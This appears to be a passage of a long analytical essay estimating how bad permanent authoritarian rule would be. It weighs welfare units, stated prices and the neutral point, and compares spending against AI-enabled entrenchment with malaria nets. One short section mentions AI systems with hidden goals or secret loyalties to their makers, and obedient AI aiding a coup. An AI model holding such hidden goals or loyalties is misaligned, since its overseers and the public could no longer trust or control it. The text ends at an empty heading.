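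The term can also override people's own judgement. It takes some confidence to tell contented subjects who say they have lost nothing that they have lost a fifth of every year, and many people are reluctant to make that kind of judgement. *Adaptive Preferences: An Empirical Investigation of Feminist Perspectives* found that members of the public, when asked about a woman who endures domestic violence, often saw her attitude as rational, free and true to who she was.

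Nussbaum's defence is that a government should protect people's options without making anyone use them, so a person who doesn't care about politics can ignore it. This works well for writing a constitution, since a contented person loses little by having a vote they never use, but less well for spending a limited budget. If a high weight on agency moves money from bed nets to preventing entrenchment, some people will die of malaria to protect an option that others might never want.

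However, nobody alive today has grown up in scenario A, and an estimate made now doesn't have to override the wishes of most adults. Many adults say they want free elections and would give up income to keep them. The charge of paternalism is strongest for today's young children, who haven't formed a view, and for people who already say they prefer a strong ruler.

The most practical objection is double counting, since stated prices already include the value people place on political power. General measures of capability also overlap with other terms. *Are Quality-Adjusted Life Years a Good Proxy Measure of Individual Capabilities?* examines how far health measures already reflect what people are able to do. An analyst could easily start with 0.12 DALYs from stated prices, add 0.014 for lower life satisfaction and 0.07 from a capability questionnaire, and raise the loss to about 0.20 without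 finding any new harm.

### Four ways to handle agency

The simplest option is to leave agency out and say so. With no loss of health or income, the burden of scenario A is then 0.014 DALYs per person per year, the central estimate for felt wellbeing, and a contented subject is counted as losing nothing. This suits a hedonist, and it keeps the estimate comparable with most health economics. But readers may take a low number to mean that permanent authoritarian rule is nearly harmless, when the analyst has only chosen not to measure one kind of harm.

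The weight for agency could come from people who have known both systems. Nussbaum traces this idea to John Stuart Mill, who held that people who have tried both liberty and its absence prefer liberty. Neither gives a number, but the conjoint prices provide a rough one. At HM Treasury's main rate, free elections are worth between 0.13 and 0.30 DALYs a year in Argentina, Mexico, the Philippines, South Africa, Spain and Portugal, where many older people remember a time without them. The average is about 0.20, and subtracting the felt loss of 0.014 leaves about 0.19 for agency.

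That estimate is probably too high for scenario A, because these people would pay partly to avoid the poverty or brutality they remember. The samples also include young adults who have known only the newer system. A better estimate would use only people old enough to remember both systems, and would include countries such as Russia, where what followed the end of one-party rule disappointed many people.

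Researchers developed ICECAP-A, a short questionnaire, from interviews with British adults. *Assessing the validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure for adults with depression* describes its five items: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. People rate each one on four levels, from no capability to full capability. *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument* gives the weights, which come from the British public. Stability and attachment each account for about 22% of the total and the other three for about 18% each. A person's score is the sum of the values for the five items. For example, if someone goes from level 2 to level 4 on stability, 1 to 3 on attachment, 2 to 3 on autonomy, 3 to 4 on achievement and 1 to 2 on enjoyment, their score rises from 0.32 to 0.82.

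"Autonomy" here means being independent and not a burden on others, so it is not a ready-made agency term. No item covers political freedom. The contented subject could honestly choose the top level for all five, and the measured loss would be zero. The gap is wider in the Chinese version used in *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases*, where the introduction to the questionnaire explains that capability concerns health, work, family finances and social relationships. That study also used the British weights because no Chinese ones existed, so the scores reflect British views of what matters.

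An analyst could overrule the answers and lower everyone's autonomy by one level, from 3 to 2, which would subtract 0.156 − 0.084, or about 0.07. Removing autonomy entirely would subtract about 0.18. But people in scenario A still run their own daily lives, so either reduction is hard to justify. The figures also aren't DALYs. In the related measure for older people, *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* sets zero at having no capability, and a person in that state might still prefer it to death.

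ICECAP would be more useful if someone tested it on a loss of freedom. *Estimating loss in capability wellbeing* asked adults in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands to fill it in separately for the present, the first Covid lockdown and the months before that lockdown. Researchers could do the same with people who have lived through a change of regime. Lockdowns are a poor substitute because they kept people from their friends and work, which affect the score whoever is in power.

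The analyst can also leave agency out of the welfare total and report the person-years of lost freedom beside it. Permanent entrenchment in a democracy the size of the United States would appear as a loss of about 0.2 billion DALYs and 14 billion person-years of freedom. Counting the years that contented subjects live without freedom doesn't require deciding what their freedom is worth.

The table compares these options with the average price from the eight-country experiment. It treats ICECAP points as DALYs, which is generous.

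| Treatment of agency | Typical person in A, DALYs a year | Contented subject, DALYs a year | Total for 14 billion person-years, DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.014 | 0 | 0.2 billion |
| Average stated price | 0.12 | 0 | 1.7 billion |
| Price where people have known both systems | 0.20 | 0.19 | 2.8 billion |
| ICECAP, people's own answers | Close to 0 | 0 | Close to 0 |
| ICECAP, autonomy lowered one level | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1 billion |
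| Person-years reported separately | 0.014 | 0 | 0.2 billion, plus the 14 billion years |

The totals assume that everyone is like the typical person. The stated price can't settle whether contented subjects lose anything, because their own price is zero. Only the third and fifth rows show a loss for them, and both require the analyst to apply a value they don't share.

Reporting person-years separately is the best default for scenario A, with 0.12 and 0.20 as alternatives for readers who accept the reasoning behind them. Its drawback is that a funder choosing between this and bed nets still needs a single number. Readers can get one by choosing their own weight, w, for a year without political power:

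Full loss = welfare total without agency + w × person-years of lost freedom

In the American example, a w of just 0.014 doubles the loss, from 0.2 billion to 0.4 billion DALYs. A reader who thinks a year of comfortable powerlessness is even 2% worse than a year of comfortable freedom must therefore accept that nobody feels most of the harm in scenario A.

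## Putting the estimate together

If permanent authoritarian rule began everywhere today, it would cost people now alive about 193 billion person-years of freedom, after allowing for the years that people in autocracies would have spent unfree anyway. Suppose each of those years is half a point worse on the 0 to 10 life-satisfaction scale. Half a point is an illustrative figure near the edge of what the before-and-after studies allow. The loss is then:

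193 billion × 0.5 = 97 billion WELLBYs

Now compare the death of all 8.2 billion people. If they would have had 40 more years each at an average satisfaction of 5.5, and the neutral point is 2, that costs:

8.2 billion × 40 × (5.5 − 2) = 1,148 billion WELLBYs

Permanent autocracy is therefore about 8% as bad as universal death. The 8% is the product of two fractions. The 193 billion person-years are 59% of the 328 billion years that everyone alive has left, and the half-point loss is 14% of the 3.5 points that a year of life is worth.

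The average life rating of 5.5 is approximate but reasonable. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) ranks 147 countries by how people rated their lives between 2023 and 2025. India averages 4.5, China 6.1 and the median country 5.9. Using 5 instead of 5.5 would raise the 8% to 10%, and using 6 would lower it to 7%.

Discounting also makes little difference. HM Treasury discounts future wellbeing by 1.5% a year for the first 30 years and by slightly less after that. A constant 1.5% rate lowers the ratio from 8% to 7%, because people in autocracies lose most of their freedom in later years, when they might otherwise have become free, while people who die also lose the earlier years, which are discounted less.

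### Moving the neutral point

The neutral point doesn't affect the 97 billion WELLBYs, but it changes the cost of death and so the ratio.

| Neutral point | Cost of universal death, billion WELLBYs | Permanent autocracy as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,804 | 5% |
| 1 | 1,476 | 7% |
| 2 | 1,148 | 8% |
| 2.82 | 879 | 11% |
| 5 | 164 | 59% |

*Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight survey estimates of the neutral point, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. If the neutral point were 6.05, the average person would be better off dead and universal death would count as a benefit.

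Much of the spread comes from the wording of the questions. The estimate of 5.30 came from asking where satisfaction balances dissatisfaction, and the 6.05 from asking what level would make an extra year minimally acceptable. The other six, which average 1.9, came from asking people to compare life with death or non-existence, or to say when life stops being worth living. Those questions are better suited to a comparison with death. Weighting all eight estimates by sample size gives 2.58, but nearly all the weight falls on two estimates from one unpublished survey of 1,800 people in Brazil, China and Britain. None of the other samples exceeds 128 people.

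Dupret and Plant see some logic in a neutral point of 5, since a person who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied presumably has zero wellbeing. But it implies that extending the life of an average Indian does harm. A neutral point of 0 implies that no life can be bad, even one of constant agony. They also suggest that if wellbeing consists in people's own judgement of their lives, people may get to decide when life is worth continuing. That favours the answers near 2, so 2 is the best default here, with 0 and 2.82 as alternatives. At 5, the ratio depends mostly on how far the world's average is above the neutral point. Lowering the average from 5.5 to 5.4 would raise the ratio from 59% to 74%.

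### Pricing the same years by stated choice

The conjoint experiments give a second estimate. The American price for free elections, 125% of average income, equals a loss of 0.81 log units a year, and the price in urban China, 26%, equals 0.23. Multiplying by the number of life-satisfaction points that one log unit of income buys turns them into WELLBYs:

American price: 0.81 × 1.96 = 1.6 points a year, or 307 billion WELLBYs

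Chinese price: 0.23 × 1.96 = 0.46 points a year, or 88 billion WELLBYs

If everyone valued elections as Americans do, losing them permanently would be 27% as bad as universal death. If everyone valued them as Chinese people do, it would be 8% as bad, almost the same as in the half-point example.

The 1.96 is HM Treasury's coefficient. Helliwell and colleagues estimate a much lower one, 0.297, from 155 countries.

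| Points of satisfaction per log unit of income | American price | Chinese price |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 307 billion WELLBYs (27%) | 88 billion WELLBYs (8%) |
| 0.297 | 47 billion WELLBYs (4%) | 13 billion WELLBYs (1%) |

The lower coefficient is probably too low for this purpose. The regression behind it controls for healthy life expectancy, perceived corruption and whether people have someone to count on, so it leaves out any effect income has by improving them. It also uses national income per person, whereas the conjoint experiments varied the respondent's own income.

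The higher coefficient has problems too. HM Treasury started from 1.25 on a 1 to 7 scale and converted it to a 0 to 10 scale by multiplying by 11/7, the ratio of the numbers of possible answers. Multiplying by 10/6, the ratio of the numbers of steps between the ends of the scales, would be more natural and would give 2.08, which is only 6% higher.

A more serious problem is that the conversion relies on the relative sizes of effects. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) re-estimated more than 40,000 coefficients from over 80 papers, allowing for unequal steps on the wellbeing scale. The direction of the effects rarely changed, but their relative sizes were unreliable even when the steps were only mildly unequal. We can therefore be fairly confident that income raises satisfaction, but much less confident about how many points a doubling of income adds.

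Sampling error matters far less. The 95% interval for the American price runs from about 106% to 144%, or only 0.72 to 0.89 log units. The gap between the two countries is also much wider than the differences Adserà and colleagues estimate within them. Prices for the middle half of respondents run from 91% to 151% in the United States and from 19% to 36% in China.

It would be odd to apply either the American or the Chinese valuation of freedom to the whole world. The population-weighted average of all eight countries in the experiment, 0.43 log units, gives a better central figure of 163 billion WELLBYs, or 14% of the loss from universal death. Using the American valuation for people now in democracies and the Chinese valuation for people now in autocracies gives 185 billion WELLBYs, or 16%, but this values freedom least for the people who have had least of it.

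The wellbeing and stated-preference methods can give different values. HM Treasury expects them to match only when people choose purely for their own satisfaction, and advises analysts to consider whether the gap is plausible. In its example, a study of flooding for a British water company, sewage inside a home was valued at £145,220 by the wellbeing method and £101,500 by stated preference. Flooding outside the home was valued at £16,375 and £7,200 respectively. The wellbeing values are higher, perhaps because they came from households that had been flooded, while the stated-preference values came from a survey about hypothetical risks.

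For elections, the stated price is instead larger than the felt loss. It averages 0.84 points a year, about four times the central estimate of 0.2 points for the felt loss in scenario B, where rule resembles that of today's closed autocracies. Either people care about more than their own satisfaction or they exaggerate, and the existing experiments can't show which.

### Which losses may be added together

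The What Works Centre for Wellbeing points out that, under British appraisal rules, analysts should avoid counting the same benefit or cost twice through different valuation methods. That could happen here, because a fall in life satisfaction can already include the effects of poverty and illness, and a stated price can already include the fall in satisfaction.

The analyst should add lost income to a WELLBY estimate if the study behind it held income constant, because the estimate then leaves out the effect of being poorer. Otherwise, adding lost income counts it twice. In HM Treasury's example of a youth programme, finding work brings a young person income worth £25,094 a year, weighted upward for their low earnings, and also £5,980 of wellbeing. The two can be added because the wellbeing study controlled for income.

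The same rule applies to illness. HM Treasury uses QALYs to cross-check a wellbeing estimate, not to add to it. An analyst should always add the years lost to early death, however, because an average of survivors' satisfaction leaves them out.

A conjoint price leaves out most of the harm from poverty, crime and poor medical care, so the analyst can add those losses. Adding losses of felt wellbeing or agency would count them twice, because the price already includes them.

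| Loss | Add to a felt-wellbeing estimate? | Add to a conjoint price? |
|---|---|---|
| Early deaths and killings | Yes | Yes, with a small overlap |
| Illness | Only if the study held health constant | Yes, with a small overlap |
| Lost income | Only if the study held income constant | Yes |
| Felt wellbeing | Already included | No |
| Agency as such | Yes | No |

Timing can also cause double counting. In the youth programme, volunteering makes participants happier and may later help them find jobs. HM Treasury counts the pleasure of volunteering only while the programme lasts, because the later benefit already appears under employment. Similarly, if censorship damages an economy over 20 years, the unhappiness caused by that later poverty should be counted under lost income and not again under felt loss.

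These rules give a fuller estimate for scenario B. The central felt loss is 0.2 points a year, with income already taken out. Lost income averages 0.125 log units over 40 years, which at 1.96 points per log unit is worth 0.25 points. Early deaths cost 0.027 years of life per person-year, and at 3.5 points per year of life that adds 0.09 points:

0.2 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.54 points a year

The total is 104 billion WELLBYs, or 9% of the loss from universal death. Half a point is therefore a high estimate of the felt loss alone, but close to the central estimate once income and early deaths are included. With the lower income coefficient, the total would be 64 billion WELLBYs, or 6%.

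### Scenario A

In scenario A, where people have material abundance but no political power, the central estimate of the felt loss is 0.1 points per person per year. This adds up to 19 billion WELLBYs, or 1.7% of the loss from universal death. There is no income or health loss to add if people in a free society with the same technology would have been no richer or healthier.

Judging by national averages, a small felt loss is plausible. In Helliwell and colleagues' ranking, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and the United States all score 6.8. But Taiwan scores 6.7 and Hong Kong 5.6, which could indicate a larger loss. Neither comparison holds everything else equal. The scores also cover residents rather than citizens, so they include migrants who chose to come and could leave.

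Some people now in autocracies might gain. Without entrenchment, people in this group would spend about 135 billion more person-years under ordinary autocratic rule. If scenario A made each of those years 0.1 points better than scenario B, the gain would be 13 billion WELLBYs, and the net felt loss would shrink to 6 billion. The central estimate leaves this gain out because AI might have improved life under their existing rulers too.

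At the stated price, the loss in scenario A is 163 billion WELLBYs, more than eight times the felt loss of 19 billion. A reader who rejects stated prices can use the felt loss and report the 193 billion person-years beside it. They can also ask how much agency would have to be worth to change their mind, which HM Treasury calls switching point analysis. For scenario A to be as bad as the fuller estimate for scenario B, a year without political power would need to count as a loss of about 0.44 points beyond anything the person feels.

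### Scenario C

Scenario C is mass terror. If a regime killed a quarter of the world's people, the same share that the Khmer Rouge killed in Cambodia, the deaths alone, about 2 billion, would mean a loss of 287 billion WELLBYs.

The survivors' loss needs more than the person-years of lost freedom. Someone who would have stayed under an ordinary autocracy loses no freedom in those years by that count, but terror still makes their life far worse. So the calculation has two parts. With a quarter of the population dead, survivors lose 145 billion person-years of freedom, at 0.2 points each. All 6.15 billion survivors also bear the extra harm of terror over ordinary autocracy, 1.8 points a year, for 40 years:

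(145 billion × 0.2) + (246 billion × 1.8) = 472 billion WELLBYs

Adding the killings gives 759 billion, or 66% of universal death. This leaves out lost income, for which any figure would be a guess.

Terror on that scale has usually been brief. If it lasted four years and was followed by scenario B, the survivors would lose 71 billion WELLBYs instead of 472 billion. The total loss would be 358 billion, or 31% of the loss from universal death, and most of it would come from the killings.

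The conjoint data offer a rough check on the 2-point felt loss. Adserà and colleagues' results imply that going from rarely to frequently afraid of walking alone at night is as bad as losing about 95% of average income. Adding the average price of elections, 53%, gives 148%, or 0.91 log units. At 1.96 points per log unit, that is 1.8 points a year. This is close to 2 partly by luck, since fear of muggers is a poor stand-in for fear of the police.

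Average life satisfaction in Afghanistan fell by almost 2.7 points between the 2013 and 2026 rankings, to 1.45, and is 1.26 among women. Both figures are below a neutral point of 2, which would imply that the average Afghan is better off dead. Few people would accept that. Letting satisfaction fall below the neutral point also distorts scenario C. If survivors lost 4 points a year, more than the 3.5 that a year of life is worth, each further killing would count as an improvement. Capping the survivors' loss at 3.5 points prevents this.

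### Results

The ranges in this table come from varying the yearly felt loss, the national price of freedom and the income coefficient, with the neutral point kept at 2. The stated price for scenario B assumes that the other freedoms together are worth as much as elections.

| Scenario and method | Billion WELLBYs | Billion DALYs | Share of universal death, in WELLBYs | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
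| A, felt wellbeing only | 19 | 3 | 2% | 0–5% |
| A, stated price | 163 | 23 | 14% | 1–27% |
| B, felt wellbeing, income and early deaths | 104 | 18 | 9% | 2–16% |
| B, stated price, income and early deaths | 342 | 51 | 30% | 4–47% |
| C, four years of terror, then B | 358 | 92 | 31% | 29–34% |
| C, permanent terror | 759 | 149 | 66% | 45–98% |

The DALY column converts felt losses and income at seven WELLBYs per healthy year, and counts each year lost to death as one DALY. Universal death is then a loss of 328 billion DALYs, and the fuller estimate for scenario B is 5% of that, compared with 9% in WELLBYs. The shares differ because DALYs treat every year lost to death as a year of full health, worth seven points, while the WELLBY calculation values an average year at 3.5. Neither unit is wrong, but readers need to know which one an analyst used.

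All these figures assume that entrenchment happens worldwide. The expected loss is each figure multiplied by P, the probability of entrenchment. If P is an illustrative 1%, the expected loss in scenario B is about 1 billion WELLBYs.

### Which inputs matter most

P could matter more than any other input, because no one has a good estimate of it and the expected loss is proportional to it. The next table ranks the other inputs by the ratio of the highest result to the lowest when only that input varies.

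| Input | Values compared | Ratio of highest to lowest result |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A, felt wellbeing only, to permanent C | 39 |
| Neutral point | 0 to 5 | 11 |
| Method in scenario A | Felt wellbeing or stated price | 8 |
| Income coefficient, for a stated price | 0.297 to 1.96 | 7 |
| Yearly felt loss in scenario B | 0.1 to 0.6 points | 6 |
| Country that supplies the price | China to the United States | 3.5 |
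| Yearly chance that an autocracy becomes free | 1% to 3% | 1.4 |
| Yearly chance that a democracy fails anyway | 0 to 2% | 1.4 |
| Average life satisfaction | 5 to 6 | 1.3 |
| Discount rate | 0 to 1.5% | 1.2 |

The neutral point ranks high only because the table includes a value of 5 for it. Varying it from 0 to 2.82 changes the ratio by a factor of two. It affects the WELLBY totals for scenarios B and C, which include deaths, but not those for A.

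The political inputs near the bottom matter less than the news might suggest. Nord and colleagues find that American democracy has fallen back to its 1965 level and that the legislature's checks on the president lost a third of their value in 2025, although elections have so far held up. That is a good reason to allow for democracies failing without AI, but a 2% yearly chance of failure lowers the total only from 193 billion person-years to 134 billion. An analyst would learn more by studying how much income raises life satisfaction, or whether stated prices should count at all.

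### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to apply the full loss to everyone. Multiplying 8.2 billion people by 40 years and half a point gives 164 billion WELLBYs, or 14% of the loss from universal death, instead of 97 billion. An estimate contains this mistake if its person-year total equals the population times its remaining years. The full loss would apply to everyone only if everyone were free today, but Democracy Without Borders notes that closed autocracies alone now have more people than all the world's democracies.

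Counting no loss at all for people in autocracies, which cuts the total to 43 billion, is just as wrong, because some of them would lose freedoms immediately. Madhyamam's *India remains electoral autocracy, falls to 105 on Liberal Democracy Index* puts 3.8 billion people in electoral autocracies, which still hold multiparty elections. If a move to closed autocracy lowered each person's welfare by an eighth of a point (an illustrative figure) during the 22 years they would have spent under autocracy anyway, the total would rise by about 11 billion.

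Reading a null result as zero is harder to spot because it also happens in published papers. Prati concludes that the findings indicate the "absence of any causal effect" of regime change on wellbeing. But applied to 193 billion person-years, the 95% interval for the fifth year after a shift to autocracy runs from a loss of 99 billion WELLBYs to a gain of 87 billion. An analyst who enters zero with no range treats a lack of information as evidence of no effect. Using the bottom of the interval as the estimate is equally misleading, which is why the half-point in the opening example is only illustrative.

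Permanent authoritarian rule can't be an infinite loss for people alive today, though some people treat it as one, because they have about 40 years left on average. Multiplying a half-point loss by 8.2 billion people and 1,000 years gives 4,100 billion WELLBYs, more than three times the loss from killing everyone, but this compares a thousand years of tyranny with only 40 years of lost life. An analyst who counts later generations under the regime must also count them in the loss from universal death, which would prevent them from existing. When both estimates cover the same people and years, a half-point loss is at most 14% of the loss from death, however long the regime lasts.

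Mixing units can make the answer too high or too low. Dividing 97 billion WELLBYs by the 328 billion years of life that universal death would destroy gives 29%, because it treats one point of satisfaction as a whole year of life. Converting the 97 billion to 14 billion DALYs and then dividing by 1,148 billion WELLBYs gives 1%. Adding up in dollars the pay raises people want in exchange for giving up elections would also distort the estimate, making it mostly reflect who is rich. It is safest to convert every loss to points per person per year before multiplying, and then to check that a year of life lost to death still comes out at 3.5 points.

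## Comparing the result with deaths averted and global health

A funder choosing between preventing entrenchment and buying malaria nets needs to know how much good a dollar would do in each case. For entrenchment, that depends equally on how bad it would be and how much a dollar lowers its probability.

### Counting every catastrophe as death

A rough calculation from 2022 put the cost of saving a life by reducing AI risk at $375. It assumed that an extra $100 million a year for 30 years would cut the risk by 1% of its size. For the risk itself it used 10% over the next century, an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord. With 8 billion people alive, this gives:

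$3 billion / (8 billion × 10% × 1%) = $375 per life

But Ord's 10% is the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. That includes extinction and also a permanent dictatorship, even one that killed nobody. The calculation counts each as 8 billion deaths. Shulman and Thornley also use the whole of Ord's 10% as the risk of a global catastrophe from AI, though they define such a catastrophe by its death toll.

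To correct the $375, let s be the share of these catastrophes that are entrenchment without mass death, and w the loss from entrenchment as a share of the loss from universal death. A death-equivalent is a loss as large as the average death, which is 140 WELLBYs (40 years at 3.5 points). Then:

Cost per death-equivalent = $375 / [(1 − s) + s × w]

With w at 9%, the fuller estimate for scenario B (rule like that of today's closed autocracies), the cost depends on s as follows.

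| Share of catastrophes that are entrenchment | Cost per death-equivalent |
|---|---|
| 0% | $375 |
| 50% | $690 |
| 90% | $2,100 |
| 100% | $4,100 |

Even if half of the risk were entrenchment, the original figure would be too low by less than a factor of two. The correction is large only for spending that prevents entrenchment alone, as in the bottom row. With the half-point example's weight of about 8%, that row's figure would be $4,400.

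The $375 figure is also too low, because it counts 8 billion lives throughout the century. Many people alive today would die of other causes before the catastrophe. If it were equally likely in any year of the century, on average about 37% of today's population would still be alive when it came, and the cost would rise to about $1,000. If it came within 20 years, 79% would still be alive and the cost would be about $480.

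Faster AI progress also raises the risk. Ord assumed a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, and multiplied the two. The 50% now looks too low. At 100%, the risk would double, and a 1% cut in it would save twice as many lives for the same money. With both changes, and all the risk within 20 years, the top row falls to about $240 and the bottom row to about $2,600. That assumes the money still buys a 1% cut, and the 1% is the least certain number in the calculation.

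### What saving a life costs now

In 2022, a common figure for the cost of saving a life through global health was $4,500. GiveWell used that figure to describe a 2020 grant of $7.2 million for 1.6 million nets, which it expected to save about 1,700 lives.

Costs have stayed close to that. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives the average cost per life saved for grants made from 2022 to 2024 as $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate infants and $5,500 for malaria nets. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) describes a grant of $276 million for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which should avert 67,000 deaths. That is about $4,100 per death averted, although the grant covers only part of the cost of distributing the nets.

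These are averages, and a new donation will often go to something less effective. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says that GiveWell lowered its funding bar this year from eight to six times its benchmark, which is the value of giving cash to very poor people. The lower bar lets through programmes that cost a third more for the same benefit. Coefficient Giving also lowered its own bar for health spending and now accepts paying $100 for a year of healthy life, up from about $50, because it expects to have much more money to give away in future.

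At $100 per healthy year, a loss of 40 healthy years costs $4,000 to prevent, almost the same as the $4,100 per death-equivalent for entrenchment. But malaria programmes mostly save children under five, who might then live another 60 years. Each child's death is therefore 1.5 times as bad as the average death in DALYs, though the difference can nearly disappear in WELLBYs. Sixty years at a life satisfaction of 4.5 (an illustrative figure), with a neutral point of 2, are worth 150 WELLBYs, compared with 140 for the average person.

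The choice of unit also changes the estimated cost-effectiveness of preventing entrenchment. In DALYs, scenario B is only 5% as bad as universal death, so averting the equivalent of one death costs about $7,000, or $170 per healthy year. On the 2022 assumptions, preventing entrenchment is therefore roughly competitive with malaria nets in WELLBYs and somewhat worse in DALYs.

### Whether a dollar cuts both risks equally

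All of this assumes that $3 billion would cut the probability of entrenchment by 0.1 percentage points. The 2022 calculation used that figure for AI risk as a whole, where it was 1% of a 10% risk. If the probability of entrenchment is only 1% (an illustrative figure), a 1% relative cut is 0.01 points, and the cost per death-equivalent rises from $4,100 to $41,000. With the 0.3% that 80,000 Hours calculated for stable totalitarianism, which is probably too low here, the cost would be over $130,000. "Equally tractable" can mean an equal absolute cut or an equal relative one, and in these examples the cost differs at least tenfold between the two.

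Some work would reduce both risks. An audit that could detect a hidden goal in an AI system might also detect a secret loyalty to its maker. Better security would make it harder for a small group to steal a powerful model.

Other work could reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of permanent authoritarian rule. An AI system that reliably does what its owner wants is less likely to kill everyone, but it is also what a would-be dictator needs. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause in AI development could require a strong control apparatus and push the future in a more totalitarian direction. A pause that exempted national security work could move AI into military hands, reducing democratic oversight and raising the risk of an AI-assisted coup.

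Efforts to prevent entrenchment also face opponents, because a leader who wants to stay in power forever has a great deal to gain from it and will look for ways around any safeguard. Nobody gains from extinction, so even rivals have some reason to cooperate against it. Assuming that entrenchment is as tractable as extinction therefore seems optimistic, though if few people work on entrenchment now, the first projects might be unusually cheap.

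Returns will diminish as spending grows. Shulman and Thornley illustrate one reason with engineered pandemics. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes 0.5 percentage points, but halving the other as well removes only another 0.25. The same would apply to a law that made coups less likely to begin and an independent army that made them less likely to succeed.

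Their own figures show how much estimates of tractability can differ. They expect about $400 billion of measures over a decade to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and consider 0.5 points a better estimate. If each catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people, the cost per expected life saved is at most $80,000, or $16,000 with the better estimate, both far above $375. Most of the money would go on pandemics and at most $10 billion on AI, so the two programmes aren't directly comparable. But nobody has measured how much either would reduce the risk.

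Researchers have tested malaria nets in many trials and can count the children who survive. Even so, GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness estimates extremely rough and says people should not take them literally. A cost per life for preventing a coup that no one has attempted deserves much less trust, because it lacks this kind of evidence.

### Longer lives under a tyranny

Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has no separate outcome for tyranny. In its simplest version, people who never launch it live another 40 years on average. If they launch it and it goes well, medicine lowers everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they can expect to live another 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the risk of death, x, is low enough:

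(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

A fuller version gives life a quality weight of q₀ before superintelligence and q₁ after a successful launch, both of them positive. With m₀ and m₁ as the yearly death rates before and after, launching increases quality-adjusted life expectancy if:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

To add a tyranny, suppose that nobody dies in the launch but a small group takes permanent control. Setting x to zero shows how good life under that group must be to score higher than life today:

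q₁ / q₀ > m₁ / m₀ = 40 / 1,400, or about 3%

People today rate their lives an average of 3.5 points above a neutral point of 2, and 3% of that is about 0.1. Living for 1,400 years under a tyranny in which people rated their lives at 2.1 out of 10 would therefore match ordinary life today. Scenario B keeps about 85% of present quality, and scenario C, mass terror, keeps 43% for the survivors if they rate each year two points lower than people do today. By this measure, both would be enormous improvements on ordinary life today.

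Discounting makes the test much stricter because most of the extra years are far in the future. Bostrom considers yearly discount rates of 1.5% and 3%, which raise the break-even quality to 39% and 56%. Survivors in scenario C would pass at 1.5% but fail at 3%, while those in scenario B would pass at both rates.

The tyranny also barely changes the decision to launch. Suppose there is no discounting, and a launch that kills nobody is equally likely to lead to scenario B or to a free society as good as today's. Average quality of life after such a launch is about 92% of today's, and the highest acceptable risk of death falls only from 97.1% to 96.9%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 33% to 28%.

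This test compares an unfree future with superintelligence to a present without it. Someone trying to prevent entrenchment usually chooses instead between free and unfree futures that both have superintelligence. People would live long in either future, so longer lives add centuries of lost freedom to the unfree one. A person's expected time under the regime is still 1/(h + m), where h is the yearly chance that it ends and m is the death rate.

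| Yearly chance that the regime ends | Expected years with a 40-year life expectancy | With a 1,400-year life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 20 |
| 2.5% | 20 | 39 |
| 0.5% | 33 | 175 |
| 0 | 40 | 1,400 |

If life expectancy is 1,400 years, permanence can multiply the time people spend under the regime by about 70 instead of three. A regime that falls within a century or two does limited extra harm to people who live this long, so nearly all the expected loss comes from regimes that never fall.

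Longer lives also make entrenchment worse compared with death. If everyone would otherwise live 1,400 years, someone now in an autocracy would probably be free for all but the first 50 or so. Permanent entrenchment would make them spend those free years under autocracy, so the loss in scenario B rises from 9% of the loss from universal death to about 15%. This assumes that democracies last. If each democracy had a 1% chance of failing each year and each autocracy had a 2% chance of becoming free, people would spend about a third of their long lives under autocracy anyway, and the figure would be 10%.

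The assumption that quality of life is positive matters more. If a regime kept people alive for 1,400 years at a satisfaction of 1, one point below neutral, each would lose 1,400 WELLBYs compared with dying at once. That is ten times the loss from an average death today. The estimate for scenario C excludes this possibility because it caps losses at the value of a year of life. The ruler might also withhold the medicine from opponents.

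### What quality-adjusted years leave out

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper counts people's wellbeing but mostly ignores what they want. Haggstrom expects that ordinary people, if asked what risk of everyone dying in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, would find the question crazy rather than answer 95% or even 1%. People may also care about future generations, which the paper sets aside. Haggstrom thinks building superintelligence should at least require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

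Bostrom has replied to similar criticism by agreeing that people have preferences that a QALY calculation doesn't capture. He defends the paper as a study of one moral view, which could form part of a more plausible whole, and says he would not endorse that view all things considered. The paper does discuss people's concern for others, but argues that the wishes of grandparents who want more time for their grandchildren and those of children who want a cure for their parents roughly cancel out.

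That is a fair defence of studying one view at a time, but it doesn't cover political freedom, because the wish to govern oneself has no obvious opposite to cancel it. An analyst could add political freedom to the model by subtracting the average value people say they place on free elections, which is 0.84 points a year, or 24% of the value of a year of life. But this wouldn't outweigh the extra years of life under a long-lived tyranny. The tyranny would still keep 76% of present quality, and it needs only 3% because people would live 35 times as many years.

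Anyone who would still refuse the trade must therefore think either that extra centuries are worth much less than the first 40 years or that no number of years makes up for ruling people without their consent. Bostrom considers the first possibility, noting that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them, and some versions of the model give later years less value. The second possibility is a limit on what anyone may do to people, so it doesn't belong in a welfare estimate, but a decision-maker can apply it alongside one.

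### What a government would pay

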